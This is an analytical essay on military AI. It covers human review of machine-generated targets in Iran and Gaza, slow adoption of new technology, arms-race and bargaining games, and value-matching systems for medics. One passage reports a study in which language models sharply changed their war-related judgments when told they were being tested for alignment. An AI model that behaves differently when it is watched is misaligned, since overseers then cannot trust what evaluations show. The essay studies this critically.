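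But armed forces buy targeting software partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If 20 people each spent 12 hours only on review, they could give 1,000 targets about 14 minutes each, and they would have less time than that because they must also do the cell's other work. A force that wants careful review will therefore struggle to get the full saving in staff.

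Little is known about how people reviewed the targets in Iran. According to Defense One (2026), an intelligence staff usually builds a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, specialists match targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. Cooper said that AI cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but public accounts do not show which of these steps it shortened. They also omit the time spent on each target, the number of reviewers and the number of proposals they rejected. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

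Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington in September also doubted that human approval was enough to ensure control. More time would not always have been enough, since a reviewer with 30 minutes to check the Minab school would still have needed a current photograph to catch the mistake.

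The evidence on Gaza is more detailed but disputed. Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants, to the journalist Yuval Abraham. One said he spent 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day and had "zero added-value as a human", according to Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*. The sources are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, Kahn and her co-authors think the early accounts of approvals in seconds were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted.

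If the officer's account is right, lack of time can hardly explain why he spent only 20 seconds on each target. Reviewing 60 targets at that speed takes 20 minutes, and in an eight-hour shift he could have given each one eight minutes. Even spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked in the early weeks of the war would have taken 100 reviewers about 23 eight-hour days. The military had a target directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts, according to RUSI, a British defence research institute. If Kahn and her co-authors are right instead, the decisive choice was where to set the threshold, which is judgment in the strict sense. Under both accounts, people with authority decided how much error to accept.

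### Options that never reach the commander

Even a careful reviewer can judge only what appears on the screen. Talbert calls this problem the triage trap and distinguishes it from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system prefers. In the triage trap, the system removes the other targets before the commander looks, so the commander can only approve or refuse the one that is left.

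Suppose the drone crew has one missile and the software has found two trucks. One has an 85 percent chance of being a launcher and stands beside a row of houses, and the other has an 80 percent chance and stands in an empty field. If the software shows only the most likely target, the commander sees only the truck beside the houses. Most commanders who saw both would choose the one in the field. The software's estimates may be perfect, but its designers chose to rank targets by probability alone. In effect they decided, before anyone knew about these houses, that the risk to the houses should not affect which truck the commander sees.

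Approval rates and error rates cannot reveal this problem, because the person may respond sensibly to each option shown. Finding it requires a record of what the system left out. Talbert adds that enemies can exploit the problem by learning which signs push a target up the list and placing those signs on decoys.

A general-purpose model can also narrow the options by staying within the terms its users give it. In another War College exercise in July 2025, students wrote a US policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario nor the students mentioned Taiwan, and the AI did not bring it up. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot, by design, reason about things without precedent, but one exercise with one model is too little evidence for that claim, and the students missed Taiwan as well. They are right, though, that an adviser that shares its users' blind spots will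 not widen their choices. The students did improve on the AI's first recommendation in one respect, by making their final proposal far less aggressive.

The number of possible targets matters as well as the choice among them. The laws of war never require an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have often refrained, sometimes for moral reasons and sometimes because they lacked the capacity. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, another legal scholar, argue that software removes the limit on capacity. In their illustration, human analysts might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system might generate 50 a day.

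When targets were scarce, the shortage helped limit strikes. Once they are plentiful, somebody has to decide which lawful targets are not worth striking, a question of value that appears on no approval screen. Shereshevsky describes this as a theoretical argument and says it remains unknown whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy less without the software. One remedy he and Shany consider is to presume that a strike is illegal if it relies on such a system and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. This would move part of the judgment from the commander to the people who write the rule.

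### Whether human review can be made to work

Judgment can become more valuable without anyone supplying more of it. The economists' result concerns what good judgment would add, but an organization that measures itself by targets struck has little reason to seek it. Feldstein told O'Connor that the systems don't address the bigger question of whether more and faster strikes lead to victory, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with success. Cooper says that the campaign achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. In late November, however, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. If Feldstein is right, too little judgment went into deciding what the strikes in Iran were for, and no amount of checking individual targets would have made up for that.

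Defenders of human review accept that putting a person in front of a screen is no protection in itself. Kahn writes that the idea of a "human-in-the-loop" creates a false sense of security, but argues that armed forces are unusually able to do better because they can choose and train their users, test their systems, write the procedures and draw on decades of experience with complex automation. Patricia Brennan, the US Air Force officer who wrote the Washington Institute's analysis, calls for analysts who know when to question a machine's recommendation. The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is some evidence that such people exist, though nobody has yet shown that training produced them.

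Talbert proposes that the person who finds a target should not be the one who authorizes the strike, and that the system should show its recommendation but hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a view. Hiding only the score protects less than the West Point procedure, in which participants answered before they saw any advice. It might not have prevented the anchoring at the War College, where the recommendation itself misled the team. Talbert also proposes that questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it, and that whoever authorizes a strike should state in one sentence why the target qualifies. To escape the triage trap, he would have doctrine require systems to show competing explanations and alternative targets. He concedes that these measures need staff and time, that small units may not have enough of either, and that people under pressure will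 find ways around them.

None of this suits missile defence, where people may have only seconds to decide. For such cases, a RUSI commentary recommends making the judgment earlier, when people have full information and no deadline. The radar crew took this approach by writing the rule beforehand.

Armed forces could measure whether their reviewers catch mistakes. Airports do something similar when they project images of fictitious weapons onto baggage inspectors' X-ray screens during their shifts and count how many the inspectors find. A headquarters could mix known false targets into the queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a pilot, and compare how many of them reviewers reject when given 20 seconds, five minutes or half an hour. That would give commanders the two numbers used in the drone crew's table, the share of errors people catch and the share of good targets they wrongly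 reject, measured under the pressure of a real campaign.

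## Whether dependence on data and judgment slows military AI competition

One argument for expecting slower competition is that AI depends on good data and clear judgment, which are scarce in war, so it brings military advantage slowly. A government that moves first would then gain little over one that moves later, and rivals would feel less pressure to hurry. Armed forces that rely on outdated target lists and hurried review also make serious mistakes. A government that knows this has a reason to wait until its data and staff are ready, and if its rivals know it too, they may all take their time.

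Goldfarb and Lindsay do not conclude that dependence on data and judgment slows military AI competition. They question whether AI will speed up combat, which is separate from how fast governments will adopt it. They expect wars to become longer, more ambiguous and more contested, and they expect skills, leadership, doctrine, policy and culture to sort "winners from losers in security competition". A government could accept the whole argument and still decide to hurry, because training staff and rewriting doctrine take longer than buying software.

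### Whether data and judgment are scarce for everyone

The evidence from Iran, Somalia and Gaza supports the claim of scarcity, and so does *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026). Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, argues that governments often lack the data they would need to avoid a surprise attack. Some of it is hard to collect, some is corrupted, and laws and secrecy rules keep some of it from the people who need it. He expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts, but not to be reliable for judgment.

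However, competition depends on who has more of a scarce resource, and American leaders think they have more data. The current US strategy for military AI is a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists data from two decades of operations among the advantages it says no other military can copy. Much of that data comes from fighting militias, so it may help less against a large modern navy. But a government that believes it is ahead in data has no reason to wait for more.

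China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and their own newspaper has complained of a "peace disease" among the troops. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles in 2024 and found that Chinese defence experts foresaw serious technical obstacles to military AI, including problems with data. Goldfarb and Lindsay ask whether the Chinese military has the skill, flexibility and experience to use AI in war, even with plenty of surveillance data from home.

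Doubts about its officers' judgment have not stopped China's military from buying AI. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, Georgetown researchers reviewed thousands of the Chinese military's public procurement requests and found tests of AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets. An army that doubts its officers' judgment may even want AI more, hoping it will replace some of that judgment.

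Some data is scarce for bureaucratic reasons, which leaders can remove by order. Hegseth's memorandum gives every part of the US military 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data, and an office that refuses a request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Such orders can free records that one office was keeping from another, but they cannot produce recent photographs of a building if none were taken, or give commanders the judgment to decide which wars are worth fighting.

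### How slowly armies absorb new technology

Electricity is the best historical evidence that advantage from a new technology arrives slowly. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) treats electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread to many uses and need changes in other technologies before they pay off. Factories saved little energy when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their plants so that each machine had its own motor. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing productivity did not appear until the 1920s.

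Armed forces took about as long, as these examples from Ding and Dafoe show.

| Use of electricity | First military use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Electric firing of naval guns | British navy, early 1870s | Half the British battle fleet had centrally directed firing by 1914 |
| Radio at sea | British fleet, 1900 | Britain had a patchy global network by 1914 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916 to 1918, with poor results | Germany fully equipped its air force by 1938 |

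The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, and much of the delay came from a dispute over who would exercise judgment rather than from the equipment. Senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority at sea, because it let an office on land send orders to captains who had previously made their own decisions.

Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, describes similar delays today in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). He sorts their causes into eight kinds, which range from technical limits and a weakened industrial base to testing, training and the time people take to approve the use of force. The Army needed 12 years to replace its fitness test. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012, cleared it for operations in 2019 and decided to get rid of it in 2024. As the four-step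 reasoning predicts, a warship captain put off an AI software update during the fighting with the Houthis in Yemen in 2024 because of uncertainty about using the system in combat.

Software can spread much faster than dynamos did, though. The Decoder reports that 1.5 million people a day were using GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's generative AI platform, in June 2026, up from 80,000 when it opened the previous December. A Navy program reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Steckler cites an official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, who said image recognition had raised the number of targets US forces processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude had raised it to 5,000.

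These figures measure use and speed. Steckler writes that the faster strikes on Iran have neither brought strategic success nor changed the way America fights, so the figures are compatible with a slow rise in military effectiveness. But a rival government can see the 5,000 targets a day, and it may react to that speed long before anyone knows whether the strikes achieved anything.

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case is a limited basis for generalizing and that AI differs from electricity, for instance because some AI systems act autonomously. War can also shorten the delay. Steckler expects that a total war against an equal enemy would remove most of the cultural, political and bureaucratic barriers, but that manufacturing and integration would still take time a country might not have.

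### Whether a head start lasts

If AI brings advantage slowly, it might seem to follow that moving first gains little. The research on this point pulls in two directions.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, wrote in 2018, in a passage that Ding and Dafoe quote, that if commercial companies continue to drive AI and military algorithms resemble civilian ones, the technology will spread quickly to many armed forces and first movers will struggle to keep their advantage. This would weaken the case for hurrying because rivals would catch up quickly, whereas in the four steps the lead is small because the benefits come slowly. Horowitz also recognized that the technology might not spread this way, since the most important uses might remain purely military and the cost of computing power might exclude all but the wealthiest countries.

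AI companies' experience since then supports him on the models themselves. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy the abilities of the public models on which Pentagon systems rely without breaking into those systems. They can do this through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Copying a model does not supply the data, trained staff and procedures an army needs to use it well. Ding and Dafoe argue that when adoption is slow and difficult, it favours countries whose civilian economies already have the necessary skills. Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists, sponsored research and was the country's largest buyer of electrical equipment, and its electric mines were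 good enough that Japan sent officers to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled people, and it depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. German forces intercepted Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

Russia was generally poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap without any special role for electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe compare submarines, a narrower technology that needed fewer specialists. Russia came much closer to Britain there, and some of its submarines matched the best foreign ones. The check is useful but not decisive, because it covers only two countries, Russia also had other reasons for losing at Tannenberg, and its submarines depended on German diesel-electric engines.

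If Ding and Dafoe are right, slow adoption makes an early start more valuable. Suppose an army needs 20 years to build the data, skills and organization that AI requires. A rival that starts ten years later will be behind for most of that time, and it cannot close the gap by buying better software in the last year. A government can begin preparing early without sending unreliable systems into combat, so the need for data and judgment can slow deployment but not preparation.

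### When rivals would wait

A simple game shows when two rivals would hold back from deploying AI too early. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Each government either waits or deploys AI before its data and judgment are ready. A government that deploys early gains *a* from its speed and loses *e* from its errors, while its rival loses *a*. If both deploy early, the gains and losses from speed cancel out, and each government loses *e*. The table shows one government's result, and the game is the same for the other.

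| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −*a* |
| Deploy | *a* − *e* | −*e* |
| Wait, if *a* = 2 and *e* = 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Deploy, if *a* = 2 and *e* = 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Wait, if *a* = 4 and *e* = 3 | 0 | −4 |
| Deploy, if *a* = 4 and *e* = 3 | 1 | −3 |

Each government does better by waiting when speed is worth 2 and by deploying when speed is worth 4, whatever the other does. In the second case, both deploy and each gets −3, although each would have gotten 0 if both had waited, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

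Dependence on data and judgment raises *e*, because a force without them makes more mistakes. But the race doesn't slow until *e* is greater than *a*. If *e* rises from 3 to 3.9 while speed is still worth 4, both governments deploy as before, and each loses 3.9 instead of 3. More capable AI would lower *e* if it made fewer mistakes with poor data.

The cost *e* includes only what the deployer itself suffers, such as lost aircraft, wasted missiles or anger among its own voters. Suppose each side's errors also do harm worth 5 to civilians elsewhere. How much to count that harm, including deaths, is a judgment in the strict sense. A government that counted it in full would compare a gain of 4 with a cost of 8 and wait, while one that ignored it would deploy. The families of the children killed at the school in Minab bore nearly all the harm from that error, and the United States felt it only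 as far as its leaders, voters and allies cared.

The game also makes one side's gain exactly equal to the other's loss, but governments may fear falling behind more than they value getting ahead. Suppose a government that deploys alone gains 2 from speed while its rival loses 4, and *e* is still 3. If the rival waits, a government gets 0 by waiting and −1 by deploying. If the rival deploys, the government gets −4 by waiting and −3 by deploying. With these numbers, each government deploys if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Two governments that would both prefer that neither deploy can end up deploying because each expects the other to.

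Perhaps the strongest argument for speed is that waiting may not make a force ready, because some of the data it needs come only from use. Suppose that *a* = 2 and *e* = 3, as in the case where both wait, but that *e* falls to 1 after a force's first round of use because it learns from its mistakes. A force that deploys while its rival keeps waiting loses 1 in the first round, gains 1 in each later round, and is ahead after the third. According to Steckler, Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a Ukrainian soldier told him that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it".

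This works when a failure is minor and easy to see, as when a small drone misses, but much less well for strikes on distant buildings. American forces in Somalia and Iran were slow to find out whom they had killed, and they sometimes withheld what they learned from commanders who could have used it. A force that never learns of its mistakes incurs the full *e* in every round.

### How leaders weigh speed against error

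Whether rivals feel pressure depends on what their leaders believe about *a* and *e*. Hegseth wrote in his memorandum that the United States has to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users want. In the terms of the game, he asserts that *a* is greater than *e*, but he gives no estimate of either risk.

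Its instructions follow from that belief. The department must deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and make suppliers' ability to meet this schedule a main criterion in future purchases. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by law. Officials must weigh risks as if the country were at war. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers such as testing and contracting rules as "operational risks".

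Others in the US government have followed. The Decoder reports that a 2026 Navy strategy repeats the comparison between slowness and imperfect alignment. On June 5, a presidential memorandum called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to War on the Rocks. A month earlier, the Pentagon had increased the number of companies whose advanced models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. Critics wrote in War on the Rocks that the Pentagon had not made a matching increase in its staff, infrastructure or legal capacity for evaluating the models.

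Meanwhile, the offices that could estimate the cost of errors have little capacity. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff and 80 percent to the budget of its weapons-testing office, Steckler reports. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio 2026), which describes an audit for Congress. A government that tests less finds fewer faults before a war, so it can easily believe that *e* is low.

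Hegseth's position has a serious defence. When a country is fighting for its life, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon, as Steckler acknowledges. Cheap drones and missile defences also have very different values of *e*. For a complex weapon, hurrying can itself cause delay. The American THAAD missile defence system, which Steckler cites, failed test after test in the 1990s. The manufacturer blamed rushed development and poor quality control, and the first system did not enter service until 2008.

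Steckler also warns that cutting tests may discourage adoption, because soldiers avoid systems they do not trust. If so, the need for data and judgment would slow the use of AI in the field even while leaders press ahead. A strategy document shows what leaders order, but units do not always comply, as the captain who put off the software update shows.

Leaders' beliefs about their rivals also matter. In *Policy Roundtable*, a set of essays from 2020, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues warned that countries that believe they are in a race may deploy unsafe systems and rush their integration, whatever the real gains. At the colloquium behind the essays, nearly 88 percent of participants thought an arms race over military AI was somewhat or very likely within 15 years. One contributor, the engineer Missy Cummings, noted that outsiders can hardly verify a country's AI abilities. A government could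 pretend to have advanced systems, and its rivals might spend heavily trying to match them. In the version of the game where falling behind hurts a country more than getting ahead helps it, such a bluff could start a race by itself.

Companies add to the urgency. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how American AI developers dropped or worked around their own limits on military work. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google removed a commitment not to design AI for weapons in February 2025. In late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all made agreements that gave US defence and security agencies access to their models. These firms can profit from government orders, and officials get much of their knowledge of the technology's abilities from them.

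### Competition for data, skilled people and chips

If AI needs scarce inputs, governments that want AI will compete for them. Lindsay concludes in his 2024 paper that the technical inputs of AI, including data, computing infrastructure and even personnel, "must become contested as well". Governments can start competing for these inputs years before anyone deploys a weapon, even if they do not believe their AI is ready.

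Data are the hardest input to trade for, because the most useful data come from combat. This makes Ukraine's archive of drone video a valuable bargaining chip, but it also gives governments a reason to keep their own records secret. Horowitz and his colleagues note that states may not share sensitive data even with allies, for fear of revealing too much. An alliance may therefore be unable to pool data that would help all its members.

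Money alone does not quickly fix a shortage of skilled people. Hegseth ordered the use of special hiring and pay powers throughout the department, and the Navy plans to double its number of qualified data engineers, data scientists and AI engineers by the end of fiscal year 2029. Armed forces have lost the competition for such people before. Ding and Dafoe quote Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, who complained in 1896 that most of the Navy's best electrical specialists had left for colleges and companies. A vice president of General Electric formed the US Army's first corps of electricians two years later, during the Spanish-American War.

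Unlike data and staff, advanced chips come almost entirely from a few factories, so one government can deny them to another. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Lindsay points out that dependence on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC may make Taiwan more important to the United States. That could raise the stakes of the dispute over Taiwan, which long predates AI.

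A state that lacks enough of one input may try to compensate with another, for example by buying more computing power to make up for poor data. But neither side can stop competing for an input while the other continues. Scarcity may not ease the rivalry, because even when a shortage delays deployment, each government learns from it what to acquire next and what to keep from its rivals.

### Attacks on judgment

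If a force depends on judgment for its strength, judgment becomes a good target for its enemies. Enemies can harm predictions by deceiving sensors and poisoning data, but Goldfarb and Lindsay expect them also to attack the clarity of a country's aims, the legitimacy of its methods and the unity of its allies.

They expect enemies to adapt to each improvement in AI. Enemies would respond to better intelligence with more disinformation and more devious counterintelligence, and to more efficient targeting by presenting targets that are morally harder to strike.

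With the drone crew's payoffs, such an attack could split an alliance without touching its software. Suppose that two allies must both approve a strike, and the software puts the chance that a truck is a rocket launcher at 80 percent. One ally values the death of a farmer at −50 and the other at −100. The first needs at least 71 percent confidence and approves, while the second needs at least 83 percent and refuses. If both had started at −50, an enemy could cause this split by publicizing one earlier mistake, real or invented, until voters in the second country demanded more caution.

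Allies already differ over autonomous weapons. In polls cited by Horowitz and his colleagues, 74 percent of South Koreans and 72 percent of Germans opposed them, compared with 52 percent of Americans. Those figures date from about 2020, and answers to a general question may not predict what people would accept in a war for survival. They still suggest that an enemy would try to divide allies over this issue.

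Attacks of this kind would make wars longer, since a divided coalition finds it harder both to win and to make peace. Lindsay adds that the conditions that help AI also help espionage and subversion, which tend to produce slow and ambiguous results. The shared networks, markets and legal agreements that supply AI with data also help an enemy, because it can infiltrate only institutions that are open to it.

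The war with Iran fits the prediction of a long and contested war, as fighting continued months after American commanders announced that they had met their objectives. But the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq were also long and contested, and AI had little or no part in most of them. A long war in which one side used AI is therefore weak evidence that AI lengthened it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay forecast long wars that depend on how well organizations learn. This forecast can also serve as an argument for buying AI sooner. The Navy strategy, as The Decoder describes it, argues that the force that learns and adapts fastest will dominate a drawn-out conflict. The strategy's chief measure is the time between capturing new data and changing what the force does.

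### AI in the bargaining model of war

Lindsay's 2024 paper uses the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in international relations, to analyze rivalry. In this model, two states dispute something valuable, and either can go to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is always some deal that both would prefer to fighting, if they agree about who would win and how much the war would destroy. Wars happen when they disagree about these things or cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

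Suppose that states A and B dispute territory worth 100. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A, so A rejects any deal that gives it less than 50. War is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so B will concede up to 70. Lindsay makes his argument in words, and these numbers only illustrate it.

| What AI changes | Least that A accepts | Most that B concedes | Room for a deal |
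|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| A's chance of winning rises to 85%, and B knows | 75 | 95 | 20 |
| A's chance of winning rises to 85%, and B still believes 60% | 75 | 70 | None |
| War costs each side only 2 | 58 | 62 | 4 |
| War costs A only 2 and B 30 | 58 | 90 | 32 |

If AI makes one state stronger and its rival knows it, the stronger state can demand more without war. If the rival doesn't know, no deal satisfies both. The stronger state could prevent this by showing what its systems can do, but many uses of military AI depend on secrecy and surprise, and a rival that has seen a system can prepare against it.

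AI could also make war more or less likely by changing how much each side loses in fighting. If machines replace soldiers on both sides, both lose less, so the room for a deal shrinks and a small misjudgment is enough to cause a war. If AI lets A do great damage while losing little itself, the room for a deal grows, because B has more to lose. But B may then doubt how much A cares, since sending machines does not show a willingness to suffer. Lindsay cites research by Erik Gartzke and James Walsh that fits this worry. It found that militants in Pakistan attacked civilians more often when under drone attack. Lindsay also doubts that AI will keep losses low in practice, since both sides in Ukraine have used drones in a war of attrition with heavy losses.

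The last element, what each side demands, is a matter of judgment. AI gives states more to demand, such as access to chips, data and talent. States have to choose between more influence and a lower risk of war. Lindsay argues that AI cannot make that choice for them, and concludes that its overall effect on national security is deeply indeterminate. He thinks simple scenarios of robot wars or Chinese military dominance can probably be discounted, but expects the future to be as violent and confused as the past.

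The model does not support the idea that dependence on data and judgment calms rivals, and its treatment of secrecy counts against that idea. From outside, a government that is waiting until its AI is reliable looks much the same as one that has secretly deployed its best systems. Its rival has to guess which is true, and will deploy if it fears falling behind more than it fears its own mistakes.

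## Whether more general AI removes the need for human judgment and curated data

A government that doubts its AI has a reason to wait before using it in war, and better AI would weaken that reason. How far AI can improve without people's help depends partly on whether an assumption Goldfarb and Lindsay made in 2020 holds. They treated AI as a tool for prediction and wrote that machines do not understand why their predictions matter. They therefore expected armed forces to need people to choose which data to collect, which predictions to make and which decisions to take. General AI might make some of those choices itself.

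Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He defines it as a single system that exceeds human abilities in every kind of thinking. But software that falls well short of that definition could take over much of a planning staff's work, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal in the year since he wrote. His more important claim is that judgment, which for him includes goals, values and morals, remains "as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age".

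More general AI could reduce the need for human judgment if it could learn a commander's values by predicting the commander's choices, apply values that people had written down, or plan and weigh options by itself. It could separately reduce the need for curated data if it needed fewer prepared examples or gathered its own information.

### Learning values from choices

Software can try to predict what a commander would choose, since that is a kind of missing information. Suppose the drone commander has never put a number on the death of a farmer. The software records that the commander strikes when a truck has an 80 percent chance of being a launcher and holds fire at 70 percent. With the other payoffs at +10 and −10, striking at 80 percent makes sense only if the farmer's death is valued at −80 or higher, and holding fire at 70 percent makes sense only if it is valued below about −47. The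 software can infer that the value lies between −80 and about −47, and further choices would narrow the range.

This works only if the choices reflect what the commander cares about. A commander who strikes at 60 percent because headquarters is demanding more targets would seem to count a farmer's death as −30 at worst. Software that learned from those strikes would carry the effects of that pressure into every later decision.

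DARPA (2022), the US military's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment for difficult decisions with no agreed right answer, including those medics face. Matt Turek, its manager, said that conventional testing cannot be used for such decisions because it compares an AI's output with answers people have agreed on. The programme instead measures how closely a machine's decisions match those of trusted people.

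Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the contractor's method, which scores a person on several traits based on their answers to hard triage questions. One trait is merit focus, the extent to which a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened. For each new case, a language model rates how strongly each option reflects the trait, and the system uses simple arithmetic to pick the option whose rating is closest to the person's score.

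Suppose a thief and a bystander who tried to stop him are both wounded, the thief more seriously. Using invented numbers, the model might rate treating the thief first at 0.1 for merit focus and treating the bystander first at 0.9. Software set to match a medic who scores 0.8 would choose the bystander, and software set to 0.2 would choose the thief. *ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates a real system on a similar case. With no setting, the system chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. With a high setting for "moral desert", it chose the person who had tried to stop him.

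McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested whether medics would hand decisions to such a system in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They measured the traits of 64 American military medical staff, then showed them decisions from AI systems that matched their traits to different degrees. Given a choice between a matched system and one without any setting, participants delegated to the matched one 85 percent of the time, which was the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60 percent. Participants also trusted better-matched systems more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so matching accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. Their trait scores predicted their behaviour in more realistic virtual-reality scenarios, such as the order in which they treated patients, which suggests that the questions measured something real.

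These results show that software can copy a person's priorities on a few traits well enough for that person to prefer it, but not that the copied decisions were good. A medic with bad priorities would presumably also prefer software that copied them. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, used the same tools in trials in October 2025, in which medics reviewed the decisions of a supposed lead medic and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The findings were not yet available when Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* appeared in March 2026.

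Somebody also has to choose whose judgment to copy, because medics, commanders and allies differ. Once an armed force has chosen an officer, that officer's judgment can govern thousands of cases, and the officers who would otherwise have decided them may have little left to do.

### Values written in plain language

Goldfarb and Lindsay think that war usually varies too much for people to specify in advance when to take each action. Language models make this less of an obstacle because they can apply a general instruction to cases its author did not foresee. A commander could tell a model to avoid any strike that would turn the valley's farmers against the army, without listing those strikes.

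Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that a short instruction can make a language model escalate less. They had a small model, Mistral 7B, play all eight countries in a 14-day wargame, and scored each country's actions from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran each version ten times. The average score was 6.37 with the original instructions. It fell by 28 percent when they told the model to think about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary, and by 57 percent when they told it to think about de-escalation. Making the model's choices less random also cut the score by up to 48 percent.

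Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their experiment tested only one model and did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored well. The researchers also used their own judgment in telling the model to think about de-escalation, and the model followed that instruction.

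A model that responds so strongly to instructions may also respond to sentences that nobody meant as instructions. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to take the role of a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He set the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each to low or high, and every model rated all 32 combinations ten times. By comparing the ratings, he could calculate how much weight each feature had in a model's answers, which comes close to measuring judgment in the strict sense.

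He then repeated everything with one extra sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had been the most important feature for 17 models, but with the extra sentence, civilian victims were the most important for 12.

After adjusting for the lower scores, Chupilkin found that the order changed mostly because the weights of success and domestic support fell sharply, while the weight of civilian victims barely changed on average. Among other limits, his study described casualties only as low or high, and he did not put the same questions to people, whose answers also change with wording. Still, one sentence about testing can reorder the weights that a commander using such a model would rely on.

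### Planning against human staffs

The most direct comparison of machine and human planning is a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Participants had to produce courses of action, which are plans for one problem that specify which forces do what and when.

| | DASH 2 (summer 2025) | DASH 3 (autumn 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets that somebody had already identified | Solve varied problems, such as protecting a drifting ship |
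| People | Three plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans viable |
| AI | Ten plans in about eight seconds, some unworkable | Under a minute, with 97% viable for the best system |

In DASH 2, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the figures in the table, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the AI produced plans about 400 times faster. Claude described the errors as subtle, and in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* he gives the example of a plan that assigns an infrared-guided weapon to a target on a cloudy day. The official account was more favourable. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as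 accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

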